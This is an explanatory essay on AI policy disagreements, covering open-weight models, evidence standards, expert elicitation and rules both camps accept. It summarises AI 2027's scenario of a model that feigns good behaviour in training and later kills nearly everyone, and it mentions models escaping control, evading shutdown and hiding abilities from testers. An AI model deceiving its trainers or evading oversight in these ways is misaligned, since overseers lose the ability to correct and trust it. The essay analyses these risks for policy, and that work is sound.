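*AI 2027* follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose models become better than the best human programmers in early 2027. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 excellent programmers working at 30 times human speed. AI research speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need computing power and good judgement about what to try. The faster research produces better models, which speed up research further, and by late 2027 a successor is making a year's progress in about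 a week. It has also learned to look well behaved in training without adopting the goals its makers intended. In one ending, the American government and the company keep racing China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down, rebuild the system so that people can read its reasoning, and keep control, though power ends up with a small committee.

The case for urgent action follows from the loop. If the dangerous period lasts months, a government needs inspectors and legal powers in place before it begins. The argument doesn't depend on the year in the title. Kokotajlo and his co-authors treated 2027 as likely rather than certain, and a loop that began in 2030 would leave just as little time once it started.

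Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and at a similar speed. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products. Invention can be fast, but hospitals, banks and power stations adopt tools slowly because mistakes can do serious damage and work has to be reorganised. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them.

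Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a more intelligent system will naturally take control. They argue that control depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people decide how much power to give a machine. Audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic shut-offs can keep a system in check even if its goals are not perfectly aligned. They also argue that businesses have little use for a system they cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that make society resilient, such as better defences against hacking, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting who may build powerful AI, because concentrating the technology in a few companies would create single points of failure.

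Their case against basing policy on extinction probabilities rests on more than the lack of past data. In a 2024 essay they consider three ways to justify such a number. An insurer can count past accidents, but AI has caused no extinctions to count. A physicist can calculate from a tested theory, but nobody has one for AI. That leaves judgement, and no one can check whether a forecaster judges rare events well. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none happens, the record favours the second forecaster by only about 2.7 to 1, although their estimates differ a hundredfold.

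They also argue that a government in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as speculative probabilities. This is a value judgement, so better forecasts would not settle it. An opponent can apply the same principle to companies, because people may also reasonably reject a company's decision to expose them to a danger that its own chief executive describes. A consistent defender of the principle needs to explain why it limits governments more than companies.

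The rest of the disagreement is about forecasts, and events have begun to test them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The loop in *AI 2027* begins the same way. In June, the computer scientist Mark Riedl had complained of a "hype train" about self-improvement, and other sceptics had pointed out that Anthropic had just filed to sell shares, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

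Faster research does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow that methods can improve quickly. Their argument would be weakened more if new abilities quickly gave AI systems power that nobody had chosen to grant, and the attack on Hugging Face was a small step in that direction. They also expect, and this can be tested, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly overtook teams of superforecasters, they would have to revise part of their argument.

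### Should governments act before anyone has shown harm?

These forecasts explain much of the disagreement over evidence-based policy. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted strong evidence before governments commit themselves, while Casper and his colleagues warned that this standard would lead governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. Casper's group listed 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more to meet them.

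People with identical values can disagree about whether to regulate now or wait solely because they disagree about how quickly a danger would cause harm. Suppose Nora and Omar both think there is a 5% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. A rule would cost 1 unit a year and prevent a harm of 100 units, and the government could adopt it next year just as easily. Nora thinks a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of causing the harm within a year. By her estimate, waiting a year would add 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.5 units of expected harm, which is less than the cost of the rule, so she would wait. Omar thinks the chance is 40%, which raises the expected harm from waiting to 2 units, so he wants the rule now.

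Either acting early or waiting can limit later choices. A hasty rule may be hard to repeal, which is one reason for Bommasani's caution, and a late rule may arrive after the damage. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its protections would not begin until July 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider that a short delay, but on the timeline in *AI 2027* it could be the whole dangerous period. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates the problem of delay with a story from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a day just to greet another of his kind.

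Each side also chooses precedents that suit its conclusion. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. Someone who thinks the early internet flourished because governments left it alone will draw the opposite lesson from much the same period. Whether AI resembles social media or the early internet is a factual question, but there is no agreed way to answer it.

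The standard of proof also depends on values, because it reflects which mistake a person would rather risk, the problem Douglas called inductive risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the unusually precise standard in Anthropic's draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A 1% chance of a million deaths over the next three years is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, or 200 times the 50-person threshold, yet officials might struggle to call it imminent. People who want a lower standard may think such risks are common, or may be less willing to accept them.

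### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. The developer cannot withdraw it after finding a danger, and users can remove its safeguards with fairly little further training. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain.

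A model that can't be withdrawn after release can pose many times the risk of an equally capable one that can. Suppose criminals find a harmful use for both an open model and a closed one. The company that runs the closed model notices after a month and blocks them, but misuse of the open model continues for two years, until other people build defences. The harm from the open model lasts 24 times as long, so a government might reasonably restrict it and allow the closed one.

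Defenders of open weights reply that marginal risk is what matters. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone who warns of a misuse should set out what criminals can already do without open models, which defences exist and how easily those defences could adapt. They found that the research on several feared misuses, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, did not answer these questions. The American telecommunications agency NTIA took a similar view that year and advised the government to monitor open models closely but not to restrict them yet.

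A national restriction would also remove little risk if developers elsewhere kept publishing equally capable models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish strong ones, so an American ban might only change whose models people download. The counterargument is that the first developer to release a model with a new dangerous ability does add risk, and that even a six-month delay gives defenders time. Both arguments concern e, and researchers can measure how far open models lag behind closed ones.

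The costs are harder to agree about. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and let outsiders find faults that a single company would miss. Whether outsiders would find such faults is a question of fact, but how much it matters to keep power dispersed is partly a question of values. People who care greatly about this may accept more misuse in exchange, and they may also be the most likely to doubt the misuse estimates. Licensing would affect this dispute too, because many of the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect are adaptations of open ones. C would be far larger if the law treated everyone who adapts a model as its developer, rather than only the company that first trained it.

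### Present harms or future catastrophe?

Values matter most in the dispute over which harms should come first. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, joined Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in answering the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI training. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the choices of the people and companies that deploy it. They named worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces old prejudices, and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices instead of imagined digital minds.

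On the other side, Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who stress extinction usually add that society can deal with both kinds of harm. That may be true of society as a whole, but legislatures have limited time and agencies have limited budgets.

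Values alone could separate the camps, even if they agreed on the facts. Suppose one rule would certainly save 800 people a year from faulty automated decisions in hospitals, and another would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by one in a million. Both save 800 lives a year on average. Someone who thinks that people already suffering injustice have the strongest claim to help will prefer the first rule. Someone who thinks that losing a tenth of humanity would be worse than the same number of separate deaths, because of what would happen to the survivors, will prefer the second.

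But Gebru's camp also disputes the facts. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for, and that artificial general intelligence has no defined purpose. They propose building systems for specific tasks and testing them for those tasks. They also trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with roots in the eugenics movement. The argument about testing deserves an answer even from people who reject this history. Someone who accepts that argument would have reason to oppose general-purpose models whatever the chance of extinction, so the two camps could end up supporting the same rule.

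Gebru and her allies also claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in 2025. Reading about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show how legislators or research funders divide their attention.

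Campaigners with different priorities agree on some regulation. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits. Some of these groups work mainly on products that people already use, and others mainly on catastrophe. They could agree because auditors can check for both kinds of harm in the same audit. They would probably disagree more about how the auditors should divide their time.

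### What AI experts argue about on a podcast

Sorting a dispute by hand depends heavily on which quotations one picks, so a systematic method would help. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, built one and applied it to 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which scientists, executives and writers talk at length. They used language models to break each guest's statements about the effects of AI into conclusions and supporting premises. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or an evaluation, and filled in unstated premises that the argument needed.

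The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the premises on which they clashed. A clash counted as a root if it would remain after the others were resolved. For example, the models compared the views of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy on the danger of human extinction. LeCun expects AI to arrive gradually and people's own AI assistants to block harmful systems as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

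For each type of premise, the table gives its share of root disagreements, with its share of all premises in brackets. If people disagreed equally about every type, the two figures would match. The only figure calculated differently is the 33.4% for evaluations about human relationships, which is a share of all disagreements, not just root ones.

| Type of premise | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
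|---|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluation | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

On extinction and jobs, guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and less about values than the content of their arguments would suggest. On AI companions, value judgments made up a third of disagreements. But that topic had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the difference from the expected share could be due to chance.

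Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. That agreement is reassuring, but both studies focused on the danger of AI, and neither asked people to judge a rule. In the opening condition, values enter mainly when someone weighs the harm against the drawbacks of preventing it. One comparison in the podcast study did turn to policy, and there a disagreement about values appeared. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, which is a causal question. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent policy, which Koçak and colleagues class as evaluative. One pair of speakers proves little, but the same method could be applied to testimony about the three bills.

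Using a podcast as the source limits the study in other ways. A single host chose the guests, mostly people comfortable with hours of technical conversation. The episodes end in March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown. Guests also give the reasons they expect listeners to respect, and an argument about mechanisms sounds better on a science podcast than an appeal to ideology or loyalty. Koçak and colleagues say they study expressed reasoning, which may differ from the reasoning that produced an opinion.

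Speakers may leave their values unspoken, but the reconstructed arguments include premises that the models inferred, and these make up 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the data. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. But a model can infer only what an argument needs to make sense. If a speaker believes that governments are incompetent because his friends all believe it, the reconstructed argument will include a causal belief about governments but not his friends' influence on it.

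### Can anyone trust the regulators, or the companies?

Beliefs about who deserves trust are factual in form, since agencies and companies have records, and they account for much of the disagreement about e. Sacks thinks Amodei's proposals serve the big companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, written for a left-leaning magazine, also does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but calls Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation is needed. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and tells investors that its possible market is worth $30 trillion. Much the same suspicion of companies leads Sacks to oppose a law and Noah to want a tougher one, presumably because they expect different things from governments.

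In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 AI experts in the United States, 53% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Doubts about companies were more common among experts at universities (60%) than among those at private companies (39%). As with the toxicologists, this gap could come from self-selection, self-interest or different knowledge.

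Distrust of regulators doesn't always make people want fewer rules. In the same survey, 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Some people lack confidence in an agency because they think it is clumsy and want it to do less, while others think it is timid and want it to do more. Surveys that measure only trust will therefore predict views on regulation badly.

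There is strong evidence that the public's trust in government follows political loyalty. Between 2024 and 2025, after Trump replaced Biden as president, the share of Republicans who told Pew that they trusted the federal government to do "what is right" most of the time rose from 11% to 26%. Among Democrats it fell from 35% to 9%. If people were judging only competence, both groups should have moved in the same direction. The two groups may instead want different things from a government, and the phrase "what is right" invites a moral answer. Experts may be less partisan about a technical agency, but nobody seems to have checked.

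Researchers can study some questions of trust by experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report that the factories met the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected half of the factories to have auditors who were assigned by lottery, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and their factories then polluted less.

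Anthropic's draft bill would have let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. That safeguard looks weak, because the auditors in Gujarat pleased their clients without an explicit bargain, in the hope of repeat business. The experiment does not show that officials would do the job better than private organisations, because Duflo and her colleagues changed how private auditors worked and did not replace them with civil servants. It could still narrow the dispute, since a person who expects evaluators to go easy on companies could support a rule that assigned them by lottery, whatever they thought of the government in office.

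The table sorts the disputes by what mainly divides the parties. The last column gives the best reason for doubting the classification.

| Dispute | Terms most at issue | Main source of disagreement | Is the sorting contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or slowing frontier AI | p, e | Forecasts of danger and of whether rules work | Yes, because doubts about regulators may follow political values |
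| Whether rules favour large companies | C | Facts about compliance costs | Partly, because suspicion of motives affects how people read the costs |
| *AI 2027* against *AI as Normal Technology* | p | Forecasts of how fast ability becomes power | Partly, because Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from a principle about state power |
| Acting before anyone shows harm | p, C, w | Both forecasts of speed and the standard of proof | Yes, because each side presents its standard as good scientific practice |
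| Restricting open-weight models | e, C | Facts about marginal risk and foreign models | Yes, because people value dispersed power differently |
| Present or catastrophic harms first | w, H | Values, including whose claims come first | Yes, because Gebru and her allies also dispute the forecasts |
| Trusting governments or companies | e | Factual in form | Strongly, because public trust shifts with the party in power |

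## How can facts and values be kept apart when rules have to be written?

Legislators vote on whole bills, so someone has to combine the forecasts with the values before the vote. Denver had to do this in 1974 when choosing which bullets its police should carry. The police department thought its round-nosed bullets were too weak to stop a person from shooting back, and wanted hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and would cause worse injuries. A proposed city law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them.

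Both sides brought in ballistics experts, who argued for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), thought the experts had ended up making policy and the politicians judging ballistics. They proposed a procedure that gave each group the questions it was qualified to answer.

### The Denver procedure

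Hammond and Adelman began with what the policymakers wanted a police bullet to do. It should stop an attacker while causing as little serious injury and putting bystanders at as little risk as possible. How much each aim should count was also for officials and citizens to decide.

Hammond had developed a way to find such weights. A researcher has people judge many cases and uses regression to work out how much each feature affected their judgements, instead of asking them what matters to them. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how Hammond fitted regression formulas to clinicians' judgements of 39 patients. The formulas then predicted the same clinicians' judgements of 39 new patients with a median correlation of 0.85.

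Ballistics experts then rated how well each bullet served each aim, and Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings with the weights. The table shows the arithmetic with invented ratings, where 100 is best.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Low injury | Bystander safety | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on stopping power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-nosed | 30 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 33 |
| Hollow-point the police want | 90 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 78 |
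| Another design | 65 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 |

With equal weights, the third bullet scores highest. A council member who puts more than about 58% of the weight on stopping power, and splits the rest equally, would choose the hollow-point. So two members who disagree can see that they accept the same ratings and differ only in their weights. A member who thinks a rating is wrong can raise it with the experts.

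Nobody using this table has a reason to keep the round-nosed bullet, because the third design is better on every aim. The real case was similar. Using equal weights, Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it and put it into use. The procedure was useful for finding that bullet, but the task was easier than it would be in a dispute where every option makes someone worse off.

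The choice of aims can also affect the result. Dhami and Mumpower note that the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Giving equal weight to injury, harm to bystanders and stopping power therefore put two-thirds of the total weight on what was nearly a single measurement. Treating the first two as one aim and keeping the weights equal would have raised the weight on stopping power from a third to a half without anybody changing their mind.

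A legislature could handle a licensing bill in the same way, with experts estimating p, e and the factual parts of H and C, and legislators choosing w. But most estimates of AI risk come from judgement rather than from laboratory tests like firing a bullet and measuring the wound.

### Collecting experts' judgements

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. The organisers choose the experts, break a broad question into narrower ones, and test these before using them. They train the experts on practice questions, which show them how often the true answer falls outside the range they were sure of. Many organisers also interview experts separately, so that one confident colleague doesn't sway the rest.

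Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, added a way to test the experts. His method, the Classical Model, includes questions whose answers the organisers already know, which TU Delft's *2.2.1 Questions of interest and calibration questions* calls calibration or seed questions. On each question an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, so that the truth should fall below the low figure 5% of the time and above the high figure 5% of the time. If a well-calibrated expert answers ten such questions, about one true answer should lie outside the range, and five or more would do so only about once in 600 attempts.

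The expert's accuracy score is that probability, calculated in a slightly more elaborate way. An information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores, and give no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff. In this example, three invented experts estimate the chance that a testing rule would delay a new model by more than six months.

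| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Chance of a delay over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 67% | 10% |
| Quinn | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0 (below cutoff) | 90% |
| Raj | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 33% | 40% |

The plain average is 47%, but the weighted average is 20%. Quinn gave the narrowest ranges and would probably have sounded the most authoritative at a hearing.

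Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 elicitation studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts' judgments by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. When researchers tested the weights on questions they had held back, performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies.

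The weights are reliable only to the extent that the calibration questions resemble the real one. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run danger, so Cooke's method can't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. It looks promising for C and for parts of e, such as how long an audit takes or how many companies obey a reporting rule, because similar questions already have answers.

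M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many expert elicitations, set out their limits in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). On some topics, no one knows enough to make informed predictions, but people will still give numbers if asked. Experts also tend to be overconfident. Morgan regards elicitation as neither cheap nor a substitute for research, and would use it only when the best available research still leaves too much unknown for a timely decision. He is also wary of averaging the judgments of experts who hold different theories of how something works, because science isn't decided by majority vote and the outlier is sometimes right.

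Specialists disagree about how far this caution should go. A study of ice sheets and sea level, *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, dismisses appeals to "deep uncertainty" as a fig leaf. Risk analysts have always worked with too little data and untested models, and on this view a probability only expresses how unsure an expert is, so there is no true distribution to be ignorant of. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still ask why a government should act on an expert's state of mind. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* suggests that an expert's knowledge may not take the form of a single probability. Someone who finds anything from 1% to 20% reasonable has to pick one figure, and the reader never sees the range. Experts in an elicitation on two chemicals, described in *Policy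 relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, complained that the form had no box for "I don't know". Adding that box would be an easy way to improve most surveys of AI risk.

### Panels that publish their disagreements

Describing probabilities in words hides disagreement even more than averages do. Morgan recounts that members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed about what probability they meant by calling a chemical "likely" to cause cancer. The lowest probability they attached to the word varied about ten-thousandfold between members, and some members' range for "likely" overlapped with others' range for "not likely".

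The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, therefore gives its authors fixed scales. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In 2021 the IPCC projected that, with very high emissions, the sea would likely rise between 0.63 and 1.01 metres by 2100. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, but had low confidence in that figure because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. The higher figures drew partly on an elicitation that used Cooke's method. A city designing a flood barrier can use both statements, and might build for one metre and leave room to add a second. If the IPCC had averaged the two figures, the city would not have seen why it might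 need that room.

People can misread probability terms even when a fixed scale defines them. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave members of the public sentences from IPCC reports, and many took "very likely" to mean well below the scale's 90% minimum. They understood better when the number appeared beside the words.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, mostly describes positions in words rather than numbers. Its second edition, published in February 2026, reports that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect widespread automation to lower employment and wages. It adds that early evidence showed no effect on total employment but some fall in demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The first edition reported that some experts thought people losing control of AI was implausible, some thought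 it was likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because it would be so severe. It did not give the size of each group or explain what "modest" meant.

*The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, from the research organisation RAND, groups experts on American gun laws by outlook and reports what each group expects from each law. An online tool lets readers compare the groups. Both groups gave high priority to reducing suicides and homicides, and they disagreed mainly about which laws would do so. Many people on either side might not have guessed this about their opponents.

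Publishing each camp's estimate separately, rather than an average, leaves officials to decide how much weight to give each camp, but they can do so openly. Ben, who supports a rule if he thinks the harm is more than 3.3% likely, could use the two medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the other. If x is the probability he gives to the concerned group being right, his own estimate is 0.20x + 0.0012(1 − x), which passes 3.3% when x is about 16%. He only has to judge whether the concerned group has at least about a one in six chance of being right, without deciding which group is right.

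### Who chose the questions?

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of the relationship between science and government, would object that all these procedures start too late. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise American regulators, she argued that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins. By the time an expert receives a question, someone has already decided what to measure, over what period and for whose benefit.

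In a well-known example, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per million tons of coal between 1950 and 1970 but rose per thousand miners. Both trends are correct, but someone concerned mainly with how many lives energy production takes will use the first, and a miners' union will use the second. The same choice arises with AI. If a chatbot's rate of dangerous medical advice falls from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 50,000 while use grows tenfold, such advice becomes five times rarer per conversation but twice as common overall.

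How catastrophe is defined also affects estimates of its probability. The 2023 project did not count an AI takeover that left most people alive as an existential catastrophe, so a participant who feared that outcome in particular would have seemed unworried. The two sides gave very different estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 but fairly similar ones for a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. Neither question is biased in itself, but publishing only one would have changed how divided the experts appeared.

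The list of aims in Denver was also incomplete. It took the number of shootings as given and didn't record who was likely to be shot, although minority groups were among the opponents. A National Academies guide to risk controversies makes the related argument that laypeople and experts are often solving different problems.

Hammond's procedure partly answers this objection, because policymakers chose the aims before any expert rated a bullet. If the list of aims is bad, organisers can ask more people what belongs on it. They can also ask experts openly about how the problem is framed. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends eliciting expert judgement on assumptions and on the boundaries of the system under study, as well as on quantities.

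Another reply is that a value-laden question can still have a value-free answer. Once the council asks how wide a wound a bullet makes, admirers and critics of the police should get the same measurement. This argument is convincing for wounds, but less so for the dioxin slides, where pathologists had to decide which mistake to risk as they read them. It is weaker still for the chance of an AI catastrophe, where an expert has to choose which precedents to trust. How well facts can be separated from values depends on how strong the evidence is.

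Some philosophers suggest that scientists should list the value judgements in their methods, so that readers who disagree can redo the analysis. Critics answer that a large model contains far more such choices than anyone remembers making. An easier check is to repeat the calculation with different categories and see whether the recommendation changes. If a rule looks good whether officials count deaths, injuries or takeovers, they don't need to settle the argument about categories first. Jasanoff proposes what she calls "technologies of humility", in which governments ask early on who framed the problem, who is vulnerable, and who gains and loses. A council could ask these questions before using Hammond's procedure.

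### Rules that both sides can accept

Legislators can also look for rules that each side can accept for its own reasons, without settling which reasons are right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement.

The simplest candidates are rules that cost little. Suppose a duty to disclose safety tests would remove a twentieth of the risk. In the opening example, where the original rule cost 1 unit and the harm was 100, disclosure is worth 0.10 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 units to Ana and 0.005 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.025 to Ben. Both will accept it if it costs less than 0.025, a fortieth of the original rule's cost. This calculation leaves out what they would learn from the disclosures, which might be worth more to both of them than the reduction in risk.

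The best evidence that such rules have wide appeal comes from two opposing schools, one that expects AI to be a normal technology and one that expects it to be explosive. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, several people from both schools looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement from their conversations, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and at the end of training, and that whistleblowers and outside researchers need legal protection. They want governments to build their own technical expertise. They also agree that nobody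 should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

Some of their agreement was about forecasts, for instance that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Their recommendations could still hold if that forecast proved wrong, because they chose measures that made sense whichever school was right.

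The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, searched for such measures more systematically. Its *AI preparedness* tests policies against five scenarios, including a US-China arms race and a period of international cooperation, and keeps twenty that perform well in all of them. This method favours mild measures because it excludes any rule that would be vital in one scenario but wasteful in the other four, even if that one scenario is the dangerous one.

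Incident reporting appeals to both schools because it adds to the evidence. But more reports alone could make people like Eva and Finn disagree more, unless companies also had to state how many tests they ran and how often their testers catch deliberately planted faults. Outside testing has the same weakness, and rules for it would also have to settle who pays the testers.

### Commitments triggered by a measured ability

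A stricter kind of rule is costly only if a specified condition is met. For example, if testers find that a model can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown, a law might require its developer to stop deployment until specified safeguards are in place. A sceptic expects the rule to cost little more than the testing, because they think the condition will never be met, while a worried person expects to need the protection.

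The 2023 project's figures show when a triggered rule works. If testers found those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 1.0%. Suppose the safeguards remove 30% of the risk and the harm is a thousand times their cost. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 / (0.3 × 1,000), or about 0.33%. The sceptic would oppose them before the finding and support them after it, so a rule that requires them only after the finding suits the sceptic. If the harm were only a hundred times the cost, the threshold would be 3.3%, and the sceptic would still oppose the safeguards after the finding. A good trigger is therefore a finding that would change the sceptic's mind, and legislators can ask sceptics in advance which findings would do so.

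The concerned group gains less from the compromise. Even if testers found nothing, its median estimate would stay at 22.8%, far above either threshold, so its members would still want the safeguards. They also have reason to distrust the trigger, because a model might conceal an ability or a developer might test carelessly, and the condition would then go unmet while the danger grew. Someone must also decide how strong the test result has to be, which raises the question of the standard of proof again.

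### Where the agreement ends

The joint statement doesn't propose licences or a pause. It also leaves open what should happen after an alarming discovery, and the two sides disagree about this. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on controls such as monitoring, even for imperfectly aligned systems. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which makes alignment indispensable. Both sides might therefore support a law that says when developers must act, but disagree about what developers must do. The more worried side is also the one that foresees handing important decisions to AI one day, once it has been rigorously shown to be safe.

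AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for treating some risks as "speculative" and giving them low priority, and for waiting to act until a risk is immediate. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find, partly because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. A government can't half-prepare for an intelligence explosion that lasts months, and preparations that make sense only for such an explosion look wasteful to anyone who expects decades of gradual change.

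People agree more easily when they state their aims in general terms. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that everyone needs a world in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build that world. Few people on any side would object, but Sacks and Bengio could both endorse those aims and still disagree about every bill.

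The five people who wrote the joint statement had also volunteered to look for common ground. They did not include critics who doubt that companies should build general-purpose AI at all, or people who think disclosure rules already burden startups too heavily. A rule that everyone accepts may still be too weak. If the worried side is right that the danger is 20%, a disclosure rule that cuts it by a twentieth leaves 19%.
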